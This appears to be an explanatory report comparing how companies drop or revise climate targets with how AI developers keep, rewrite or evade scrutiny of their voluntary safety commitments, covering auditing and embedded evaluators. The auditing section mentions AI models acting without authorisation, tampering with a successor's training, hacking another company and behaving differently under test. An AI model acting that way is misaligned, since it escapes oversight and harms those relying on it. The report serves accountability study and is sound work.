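| Share of the sample | 60.8% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
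| Companies with a press release on the outcome | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Companies with media coverage of the outcome | 48 | 3 | 0 |

Some targets disappeared because the firm had replaced them with more ambitious ones for a later year, but many were probably missed. Where a disappeared target was absolute, Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from the firm's published emissions, and 63.2% of those firms would have missed. If that rate held for all 320 firms whose targets disappeared, about 200 more firms missed their targets, which would raise the share that missed from 8.5% to roughly 28%. Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain them.

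Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives Finnair as an example. The airline's financial statements for 2020 didn't mention its emissions target for that year. It had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Most firms that missed their targets did not acknowledge it in their sustainability reports. The researchers found reports for 78 of the 88 firms, and only 26 of those acknowledged the failure, 16 of them in plain terms such as "missed". The media covered only three of the failures, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, and all three firms had acknowledged missing their targets.

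Share prices and trading volumes showed no significant change in the three days around the release of the results. The researchers also found no significant worsening in the tone of media coverage or in environmental scores from two large rating providers, and no significant increase in shareholder proposals on the environment. The one exception was that firms that missed an unambitious target got lower scores from one of the providers, MSCI. Only 88 firms failed to meet their targets, so the tests could have missed a small effect, but they would probably have detected a large penalty.

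When companies announced targets, media sentiment and both providers' environmental scores improved significantly, though share prices again didn't move. A company could therefore gain from announcing a target and lose almost nothing by missing it. Companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental performance, which Jiang and colleagues read as a possible sign that firms had noticed that missing a target had few consequences.

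Investors may penalise missed emissions targets only when they are publicised. In the days around the articles about their failures, Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8% and FedEx's 4.2% relative to what the market would predict, and both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. These are only two cases, and other news could have moved the shares. If the effect is real, it penalises companies that openly report a missed target, because those that quietly drop theirs avoid the headlines.

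The study relies on firms' own reports to CDP and excludes firms that stopped answering the survey. Some may have stopped to avoid reporting a failure, although the researchers thought other business events were the more likely cause.

Companies are also changing more recent targets before anyone can judge whether they met them. *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* (Salvador, 2026) describes a Harvard database of US listed companies from 2000 to 2024. Of the companies with an emissions target, 83% revised it before the target year. About 42% of the revisions lowered the ambition, 15% raised it, and the rest left it unchanged. A revision can be reasonable after a merger or a change of method, but an outsider who reads only the latest report won't know about the earlier target.

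### What the SBTi does about missed deadlines

The SBTi offers some outside control over how companies set targets. In late August 2026, its *Target dashboard* listed 11,860 companies with validated targets and 2,440 with active commitments to set one. Companies have 24 months after committing to submit a target. Until 2023, the SBTi deleted companies that missed this deadline from its public list, so Kaspereit, in *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets*, had to reconstruct the list's history from monthly copies in the Internet Archive.

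Under the policy change described in the SBTi's *Statement on the end of the Commitment Compliance Policy grace period* (2023), companies that miss the deadline for submitting targets stay on the list with the label "Commitment Removed". More than 100 businesses, including Amazon, received the label in August 2023, though they could still submit targets late, according to edie's *Business giants named and shamed for flouting science-based targets pledges*. In 2024 the SBTi removed the net-zero commitments of 239 companies, edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net zero commitments due to scope 3 challenges* reported. Nearly 60% of them had a shorter-term target in place, so the label didn't mean that they had given up on cutting emissions.

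The label is a penalty for failing to set a target. Until the new standard, the SBTi didn't verify whether companies met the targets it had validated. It did require a review every five years of whether each target still met its criteria. A company whose target no longer qualifies has 12 months to submit a new one and can apply for an extension. Just over 300 companies had to review their targets by the end of 2026, according to SBTi's *Ten things companies need to know about the updated Mandatory Five-Year Review* (2026).

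Under the new standard, companies must have their progress assessed at the end of each target period, and Category A companies, broadly the larger ones, need outside assurance for the assessment. SBTi's *Reporting And Assessing Target Progress* (2026) describes companies as pursuing targets on a "best-efforts basis". A company that misses its target may set a new one if it can show that it used the means within its control and acted credibly to overcome obstacles. The SBTi will set minimum progress criteria in a separate manual.

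This is a sensible way to separate effort from luck, which an emissions figure alone cannot do. However, it gives the assessor a lot of discretion, and the company supplies most of the evidence about its own efforts. The SBTi can withhold its endorsement but cannot fine anyone. The endorsement itself may provide limited information. Hans and Mooldijk point out that under the previous standard the fast-fashion company Shein received the same 1.5°C validation as H&M, despite large differences in the integrity of their climate strategies. Companies can still use that standard until the end of 2027. Both the previous standard and the new one bar companies from using offsets to meet their targets.

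### Mandatory disclosure in the EU and California

Disclosure laws could make it harder for companies to drop a target unnoticed. If a company has to publish its emissions every year, anyone can compare them with an old absolute target, even if the company no longer mentions it. The EU and California have both passed such laws, but in 2026 the EU narrowed its law and a court blocked part of California's.

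The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive now applies only to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, as Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026) explains. The amendment that narrowed its scope took effect in March 2026, and member states have until 19 March 2027 to write the change into national law. Nexio Projects' *Omnibus I is finalised* (2026) estimates that the amendment exempted about 80% of the companies previously covered. Large companies that the EU's earlier reporting rules didn't cover will publish their first reports in 2028, using 2027 data.

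Companies still covered by the directive must obtain limited assurance, and Accountancy Europe (2026) notes that the EU must adopt a standard for it by July 2027. The original directive provided for a later move to reasonable assurance, but the amendment removed that step, according to Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized*.

California's SB 253 applies to US companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Their first scope 1 and 2 reports were due on 10 November 2026, three months later than the state had planned. On 9 November, a federal appeals court declined to block those reports but held that the requirement to report scope 3 from 2027 was probably unconstitutional. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judges treated emissions from a company's own operations as commercial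 facts relevant to investors, but scope 3 as information about the conduct of others. They also found that suppliers' data and industry averages weren't accurate enough to justify compulsory reporting.

A lower court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253, including its scope 1 and 2 requirements, can remain in force without scope 3. A second law, SB 261, which requires reports on climate-related financial risk, remains suspended.

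The penalties under California's SB 253 are modest. ECIA, an electronics trade association, puts the maximum at $500,000 a year, or 0.05% of revenue for the smallest company covered. Outside verification will come later. In the first year, California also made an exception for companies that were not collecting emissions data when it issued an enforcement notice in December 2024, according to Fenwick's *10 Things Companies Need to Know About California’s SB 253* (2026).

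Neither law penalises a company for missing its own target. Mandatory disclosure may not stop targets from disappearing. In the study of 2020 targets, firms in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure met their targets less often, mainly because more of their targets disappeared. Firms under more scrutiny may have found it less damaging to drop a target than to report a failure. Firms elsewhere may also have exaggerated their success, since they faced fewer checks on what they told CDP.

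### Whether targets reduce emissions

A voluntary target can give managers a reason to budget for cleaner equipment and lead a company to collect data it would otherwise lack, even if there is no penalty for missing it. Most firms in the 2020 study said they had met their targets, and those firms did cut emissions more than the ones that reported failure. SLR Consulting's *Are science-based targets still working?* criticises companies for quietly shelving failed commitments but argues that companies that commit tend to cut emissions significantly over time.

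The best-known figures supporting this come from the SBTi, which reported in January 2021 that 338 companies with validated targets had cut their combined scope 1 and 2 emissions by 25% between 2015 and 2019, while global emissions from energy and industry rose. The difference is large, and at least some of it is probably real.

Companies choose whether to set a target, which makes it hard to measure a target's effect by comparing firms with and without one. Suppose one group of firms plans to replace its boilers and would cut emissions by 20% without a target, while another has no such plans and would cut 5%. If only the first group sets targets, it will cut 15 percentage points more than the second even if the targets have no effect. In the 2020 study, firms with targets had higher market values and better environmental performance than other firms that reported to CDP, which is evidence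 of this kind of selection.

Companies' emissions also fall for reasons unrelated to their targets. Salvador lists cleaner grids, carbon prices, subsidies and the sale of operations. To isolate the effect of a target, researchers would need a factor that led some companies to set one but had nothing to do with their plans for emissions. Cloud cover served this purpose in the Amazon because it affected which areas were inspected.

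Selection bias is less of a problem in studies of mandatory reporting, because the law decides which companies must report. The judges in the California case accepted studies that found emissions cuts of about 7% to 8% under mandatory scope 1 and 2 reporting. The state had no comparable evidence for scope 3.

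## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments as seen from outside

An outsider can compare a company's old emissions target with the tonnes it reports later, even if the company has stopped mentioning the target. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are harder to check. They concern how a company assesses and controls the risks of its own models. No published figure measures this, and companies do most of the work in private.

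### What the companies promised

The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. They also made eight numbered commitments. The full text is in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Commitment | Evidence an outsider would need | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | The document and its date | Public |
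| I. Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Test methods, full results and the version of the model tested | Partly public |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether models cross them | The thresholds, the reasons for them and the results of the checks | Partly public |
| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds | The plan, and evidence that the safeguards work | Plan public, evidence partly public |
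| IV. Set out what happens when a model crosses a threshold and, in the extreme, hold it back | The procedure, and records of decisions about unreleased models | Procedure public, decisions internal |
| V. Keep investing in the ability to do all this | Budgets, staff numbers and research plans | Mostly internal |
| VI. Follow commitments I to V and assign people and resources to them | Job descriptions and compliance records | Mostly internal |
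| VII. Be open about implementation, with exceptions | What the company published and what it withheld | Only the published part |
| VIII. Explain what part outsiders play, if any | The company's explanation and the outsiders' own account | Partly public |

Outsiders can fully check only the deadline, by looking for a framework on the company's website and noting when it appeared.

For the first commitment, developers often publish test results when they release a model. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests, but usually only on the released version, whose safeguards may hide the abilities that matter most. They also can't tell how hard the company's testers tried, so a low score could mean that the model can't help with a weapon, or that it can but the testers gave up too early to find out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 published frameworks in *Common Elements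 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that only seven included plans to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

The second commitment is about thresholds, and the signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI's framework, for instance, requires stronger safeguards once a model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. This threshold is public, but OpenAI decides what assistance counts as meaningful.

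Even a company's own staff may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and in that case showing outsiders all the evidence would not settle the question either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a post about its framework that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge (Anthropic, 2026). It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing such tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

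Outsiders can test some of the safeguards covered by the third commitment. If a researcher tricks a released model into giving dangerous instructions, the failure is public, although a month without such reports doesn't prove the safeguards work. Security against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is much harder to test from outside, because testing it without permission would mean breaking in.

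The fourth commitment includes the strongest promise, not to develop or deploy a model if the company can't keep its risks below the thresholds. To verify it, an outsider would have to know about models that the company has never shown anyone. Announcements help only a little. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anyone can check that no new model goes on sale. But a company may also hold a model back because it is unfinished or too expensive to run, and a pause in general release doesn't reveal whether staff are training or using stronger models internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists developers' willingness to hold back a model "when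 something looks wrong" among the things that determine the risk of losing control of it.

The fifth and sixth commitments require a company to "continually invest" in safety and give it "sufficient resources", but they set no minimum amount. Even complete accounts therefore wouldn't show whether the company had spent enough.

The last two commitments concern openness, and both have generous exceptions. Under the seventh, a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. The company makes that judgement itself, so it may withhold information and still comply. It should still share the details with "trusted actors" such as its own government, again "as appropriate". Under the eighth, a company must explain how outsiders are involved in assessing its risks, "if at all", so a company that involved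 nobody could comply by saying so.

### Who signed and who published

Four more companies joined after Seoul, which brought the total to 20. The table shows what each had published by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Published by December 2025 | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
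| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |

IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, still counted 12 companies with frameworks in March 2026. By then, so, the six that had published nothing were more than a year late.

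Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks by August 2024, when METR first compared them. METR's updated comparison (2025) covered nine more by March 2025, soon after the deadline. xAI had published a draft, but its final framework was late. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) records that it came out in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit.

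A company can meet the deadline with a framework that leaves out much of what it promised, and outsiders can find such omissions by reading the framework. By METR's count, nine of the 12 frameworks contained capability thresholds. Those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not, though this isn't necessarily a breach, because the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on other factors, such as estimates of risk. The omissions are clearer for the fourth commitment. Nine frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six had both, and Cohere's had neither.

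The Seoul text gives nobody the authority to declare a breach and sets no penalty for one. Volunteers and campaign groups have filled part of the gap. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, mentions a civil society tracker released after the February deadline.

These groups depend heavily on what companies tell them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists xAI's framework as "substantially implemented" in its table *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), based on xAI's own answer to a survey. The table lists the extent of implementation at Google DeepMind and Meta as "not clear". Eight months later, the institute's broader *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade. The only other companies to fail were Mistral, which had signed the Seoul commitments, and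 the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had not. Anthropic came first. The index covers much more than the Seoul commitments, so the grades don't prove a breach, but they suggest that whether a company signed is a poor guide to how careful it is.

### Scoring what companies disclose

Two groups of researchers have tried to assess AI companies' commitments systematically. One looked for public evidence that companies had kept earlier promises to the US government, and the other graded the safety frameworks that companies wrote after the Seoul summit.

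The Seoul text lists eight good practices that correspond one for one to the commitments the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 and 2024. These include testing models with outside experts, protecting model weights, rewarding people who report flaws, and labelling AI-generated images and sound. Nine of the 16 companies that made the White House commitments also signed in Seoul, and a tenth, Nvidia, joined later.

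In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

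The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024 and so had about five months to publish anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

Companies scored especially badly on securing model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract but 23% in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, which they list among 11 companies that scored zero but give full marks in the table of scores. The average is 17% if Palantir scored zero and 23% if it got full marks. At least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point.

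Some of the high scores mean little. The average score for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, but half of the companies made no image or audio models and got their points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

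Stelling and colleagues studied only the frameworks. They assessed all 12 against 65 weighted criteria, taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. Scores ran from 0% for a practice the framework doesn't mention to 100% for an exemplary one. One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others reviewed them. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it.

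Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and all scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. At least half scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk.

These scores are low, but the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, since nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop their practices. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the 12 companies had adopted on each criterion. Most companies could therefore improve their frameworks a great deal by using provisions that already exist.

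Neither exercise measured how safely a company behaves. Wang and colleagues point out that, of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may therefore have kept the other seven and still scored badly, and it may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more or less than they write down, that a framework can earn points for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high, and that reasonable people could read the same passage differently. Their employer, the non-profit SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. They disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

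How much an outsider can infer from silence depends on how often companies with good practices disclose them. Suppose half of all developers have an insider-threat programme, 60% of those publish something about it, and developers without one publish nothing. The chance that a silent developer has a programme is then 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or 29%, well below the 50% an outsider would have started with. If only 20% of developers with a programme publish, because the rest don't want to inform attackers, the chance is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 44%. An outsider then learns almost nothing from silence, and companies have a better excuse for silence about security than about any other subject.

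The choice of evidence also changes the ranking. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), because Meta's framework is more explicit about how a disaster might unfold and how the company will monitor models after release. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, which took account of published research and other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Outsiders can judge compliance more confidently when a company promises a document and fails to produce it. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish such results.

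### When a company rewrites its own standard

A signatory writes its own framework, so it can also rewrite the standard that outsiders use to judge it. Under the Seoul text, companies' approaches to meeting the commitments "may evolve", provided that they announce the changes and give their reasons. The clause refers to all eight numbered commitments, so read literally it covers even the promise to hold back a dangerous model. A critic could reply that a company may change how it keeps that promise but may not drop it, and no one is responsible for deciding which reading is right.

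xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. Grok 4, released a month before the final version, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber evaluations, according to Stelling and colleagues. By the time xAI had a final framework, there was no such threshold for the model to have crossed.

Anthropic's revision of February 2026 is better documented. Under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that reached a certain level of dangerous ability required stricter safeguards. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place. The revision, Version 3.0, removed that language.

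Williams and Freund describe several other changes. Anthropic had promised that once its models reached a higher level of capability, its security would be strong enough to stop governments from stealing their weights. It now recommends this level of security for the whole industry instead of committing to it alone. It also removed a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The remaining threshold applies to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to match competitors' better ones if the cost was comparable.

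Anthropic gave three reasons in its post. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, for example in biology. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, no company could meet the most demanding requirements alone. Anthropic said meeting the strictest security standard, from the research organisation RAND, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It also argued that if it slowed down while others didn't, less careful developers would take the lead. One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

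Williams and Freund explain that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Since the company runs and interprets the tests, such a strict rule can produce false negatives that outsiders are unlikely to notice.

Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a widely read commentary, that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI developers as worthless. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic has become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that companies that copied its framework may now weaken theirs. They also note that a footnote in the earlier policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without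 equivalent safeguards. The pledge was therefore always conditional, but Anthropic let people believe it was firm.

Williams and Freund ended up fairly positive because they think it is better for Anthropic to admit a constraint than to keep a promise it wouldn't follow. That is a reasonable judgement of Anthropic's candour, but it is little help to someone who relied on the earlier promise, because the company dropped it before the higher thresholds had tested it.

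In exchange, Anthropic offered more disclosure. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which also covers some models that it uses only internally. Outside experts review these reports in certain circumstances. Anthropic also publishes dated safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes the outcome of one of them, which was to become at least as good, by 1 January 2027, at finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had succeeded. Outsiders can read the goal, the deadline and the method of comparison, which is more than most companies offer, but Anthropic itself set the goal, ran the comparison and declared the result.

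The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July 2026, which makes nine since September 2023. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Outsiders can follow these changes because Anthropic keeps a changelog and METR's *Published company policies* links to earlier versions. Stelling and colleagues warn that when a company keeps no such record, it is hard to tell a sensible adjustment from a weaker promise.

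When a company with an emissions target sells a plant, it may restate its base-year emissions to keep the comparison with later years fair. The Seoul text has no equivalent rule for thresholds.

Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete 60% of the tasks in a test, and the newest model completes 65%. If the company raises the threshold to 70%, the model no longer needs the safeguards, although it is just as capable as before. The change may be justified, perhaps because the test proved too easy. To let outsiders judge, the company could publish how its current models perform against both the old and new thresholds. This would work only for thresholds that the company can express as test results, and Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that the most important ones may be hard to express that way.

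### Promises made in New Delhi and at Dumfries House

Companies' more recent promises have been easier to keep. The two voluntary commitments from the New Delhi summit of February 2026 were to publish usage data and to test systems in more languages.

Outsiders can check part of each promise. They can see whether a company has published usage data, but only the company has the underlying records, so they can't tell whether it left out an embarrassing category. They can check more of the language testing. Anyone who speaks Tamil or Swahili can try a released model in that language, and researchers can run their own tests and compare the results with the company's. But a company could keep a promise to test in more languages by adding just one.

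The language commitment is easier to verify than most of the Seoul text because it concerns ordinary performance, which users of a public product can observe. But neither New Delhi commitment covers severe risks, so checking them doesn't show whether a company would hold back a dangerous model.

The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence came out on 4 December 2026. King Charles III had invited people from the AI industry to Dumfries House in Scotland that September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, then led confidential talks on the text. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the themes of the ten principles include service to people and the environment, "prudence at the frontier", human accountability, opportunities in work and education, and a fair sharing of AI's benefits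 and burdens.

It isn't even clear who has promised to follow the principles. The foundation names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as companies whose staff took part in developing them. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, citing the BBC, calls several of these companies signatories. Helping to draft the principles doesn't necessarily commit a company to following them, so an outsider alleging a breach would first have to show that the company had made a commitment.

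Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out that the principles are voluntary and carry no penalties. The foundation describes them as values and limits for people to judge their choices against, and says they aren't meant to prescribe a regulatory system. "Prudence" is hard to verify because it has no threshold. Two people with complete access to a developer's records could agree on every fact about a release and still disagree about whether it was prudent. Some of the environmental aims would be easier to check if a company attached a figure to them, such as a limit on emissions from its data centres.

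John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said at the launch that it was up to engineers to turn the principles into practice. He said this would include making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, and testing and monitoring systems as they change. If companies published specific promises on those points, outsiders would have something to check.

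## Auditors and embedded evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders can check a company's promise to hold back a dangerous model only if the company gives them access to its internal tests, records and decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators closer access in the autumn of 2026. In the same months, six companies promised the White House that they would bring in external auditors.

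### What an outsider needs to see

| Access to | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The released model | What the product does, and how well its safeguards resist attack | Abilities behind the safeguards, and every unreleased model |
| Internal models, with safeguards off | What the company's strongest models can do | How staff use them, and who monitors that use |
| Training records and the use of computing power | Which models the company trained, when, and what behaviour the training rewarded | Why managers approved each step |
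| Staff, minutes and incident logs | Whether people followed the safety framework, and who overruled whom | Anything that nobody wrote down or mentions |
| Security systems | Whether an intruder or an employee could steal the model | Methods of attack that the testers didn't try |

Records are more useful when an auditor can compare them. Suppose a company's data centres ran for 100 million chip-hours in a quarter, but its list of training runs, experiments and customer services accounts for only 85 million. The auditor can then ask what used the other 15 million, a gap that would not be visible from the list alone.

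Until recently, outside testers usually saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which tests models for deception and now does embedded work itself, points out that a company may use a model internally long before selling it. During that period, a misaligned model could start running without authorisation or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development than the final version. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs, and no test of the model alone would reveal a gap there. Models may also behave differently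 when they recognise a test.

Auditors mainly need access to people, according to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

Chiodo overstates the point a little, because an auditor can sample. If 1% of a very large set of agent logs contain a breach, 100 logs drawn at random have a 63% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and 300 logs have a 95% chance. But the auditor has to draw the sample, since a company that picks the logs can leave out the bad ones. Chiodo is right about rare events. If one log in 100,000 contains a breach, the same 300 logs have a 0.3% chance of including it, and an employee who remembers the incident is a much better lead. Jacob Steinhardt,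 who leads the non-profit lab Transluce, told Krywko that sampling what models have already done doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

No standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of an AI developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes one in detail. It defines frontier AI auditing as a process in which a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information verifies the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The evaluation matters because an auditor who checked only claims would have to pass a company that claimed very little.

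Audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm even if it is never sold.

The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

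| Level | What an audit would establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of systems and procedures, with still less taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
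| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditors about anything material | Not yet feasible |

The grades show how thorough an audit was, which readers can't tell from the word "audited" alone. Limited and reasonable assurance serve a similar purpose for emissions reports. The grades also show how far current methods are from verifying the strongest Seoul promise. An auditor who relies on the company's own list of models would miss a hidden one, so strictly speaking, only AAL-4 would be enough.

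Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors be able to interview staff and examine model internals, training processes, and records of computing power and governance. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The public would get a redacted or summary version of the findings, while the board, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full version.

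An audit of a power station's emissions for last year stays accurate, but an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. Under the proposal, auditors would therefore state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions are no longer met. They would periodically review slow-changing matters, such as governance, in depth and use automated monitoring for what changes fastest.

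To keep auditors independent, the proposal would require them to disclose their financial relationships, would standardise their terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and would impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and industry. A non-profit body, modelled on the board that supervises accounting firms in the United States, would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

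The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all now assess AI companies from the inside. They would benefit if demand for such work grew, though few people elsewhere have comparable experience.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators go further than periodic auditors because they have continuing access to a developer's models and records, much as employees do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluation on 12 September 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR this access.

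Anthropic gives METR's six-member team laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices.

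Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

Anthropic also holds that evaluators should own no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. METR meets the second condition more fully than most auditors could. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, as evaluators.

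METR released two assessments of Anthropic on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this work, a much broader right than the October terms describe. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out confidential information that might help competitors move faster.

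METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the support is missing, which is better than leaving it out without saying so. They still have to trust METR's judgment of how the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. METR reports that, even inside the company, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about what it showed overall.

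The other publication, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), checks part of the risk report that Anthropic issued in August. METR read a private version of the report and extensive other data. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

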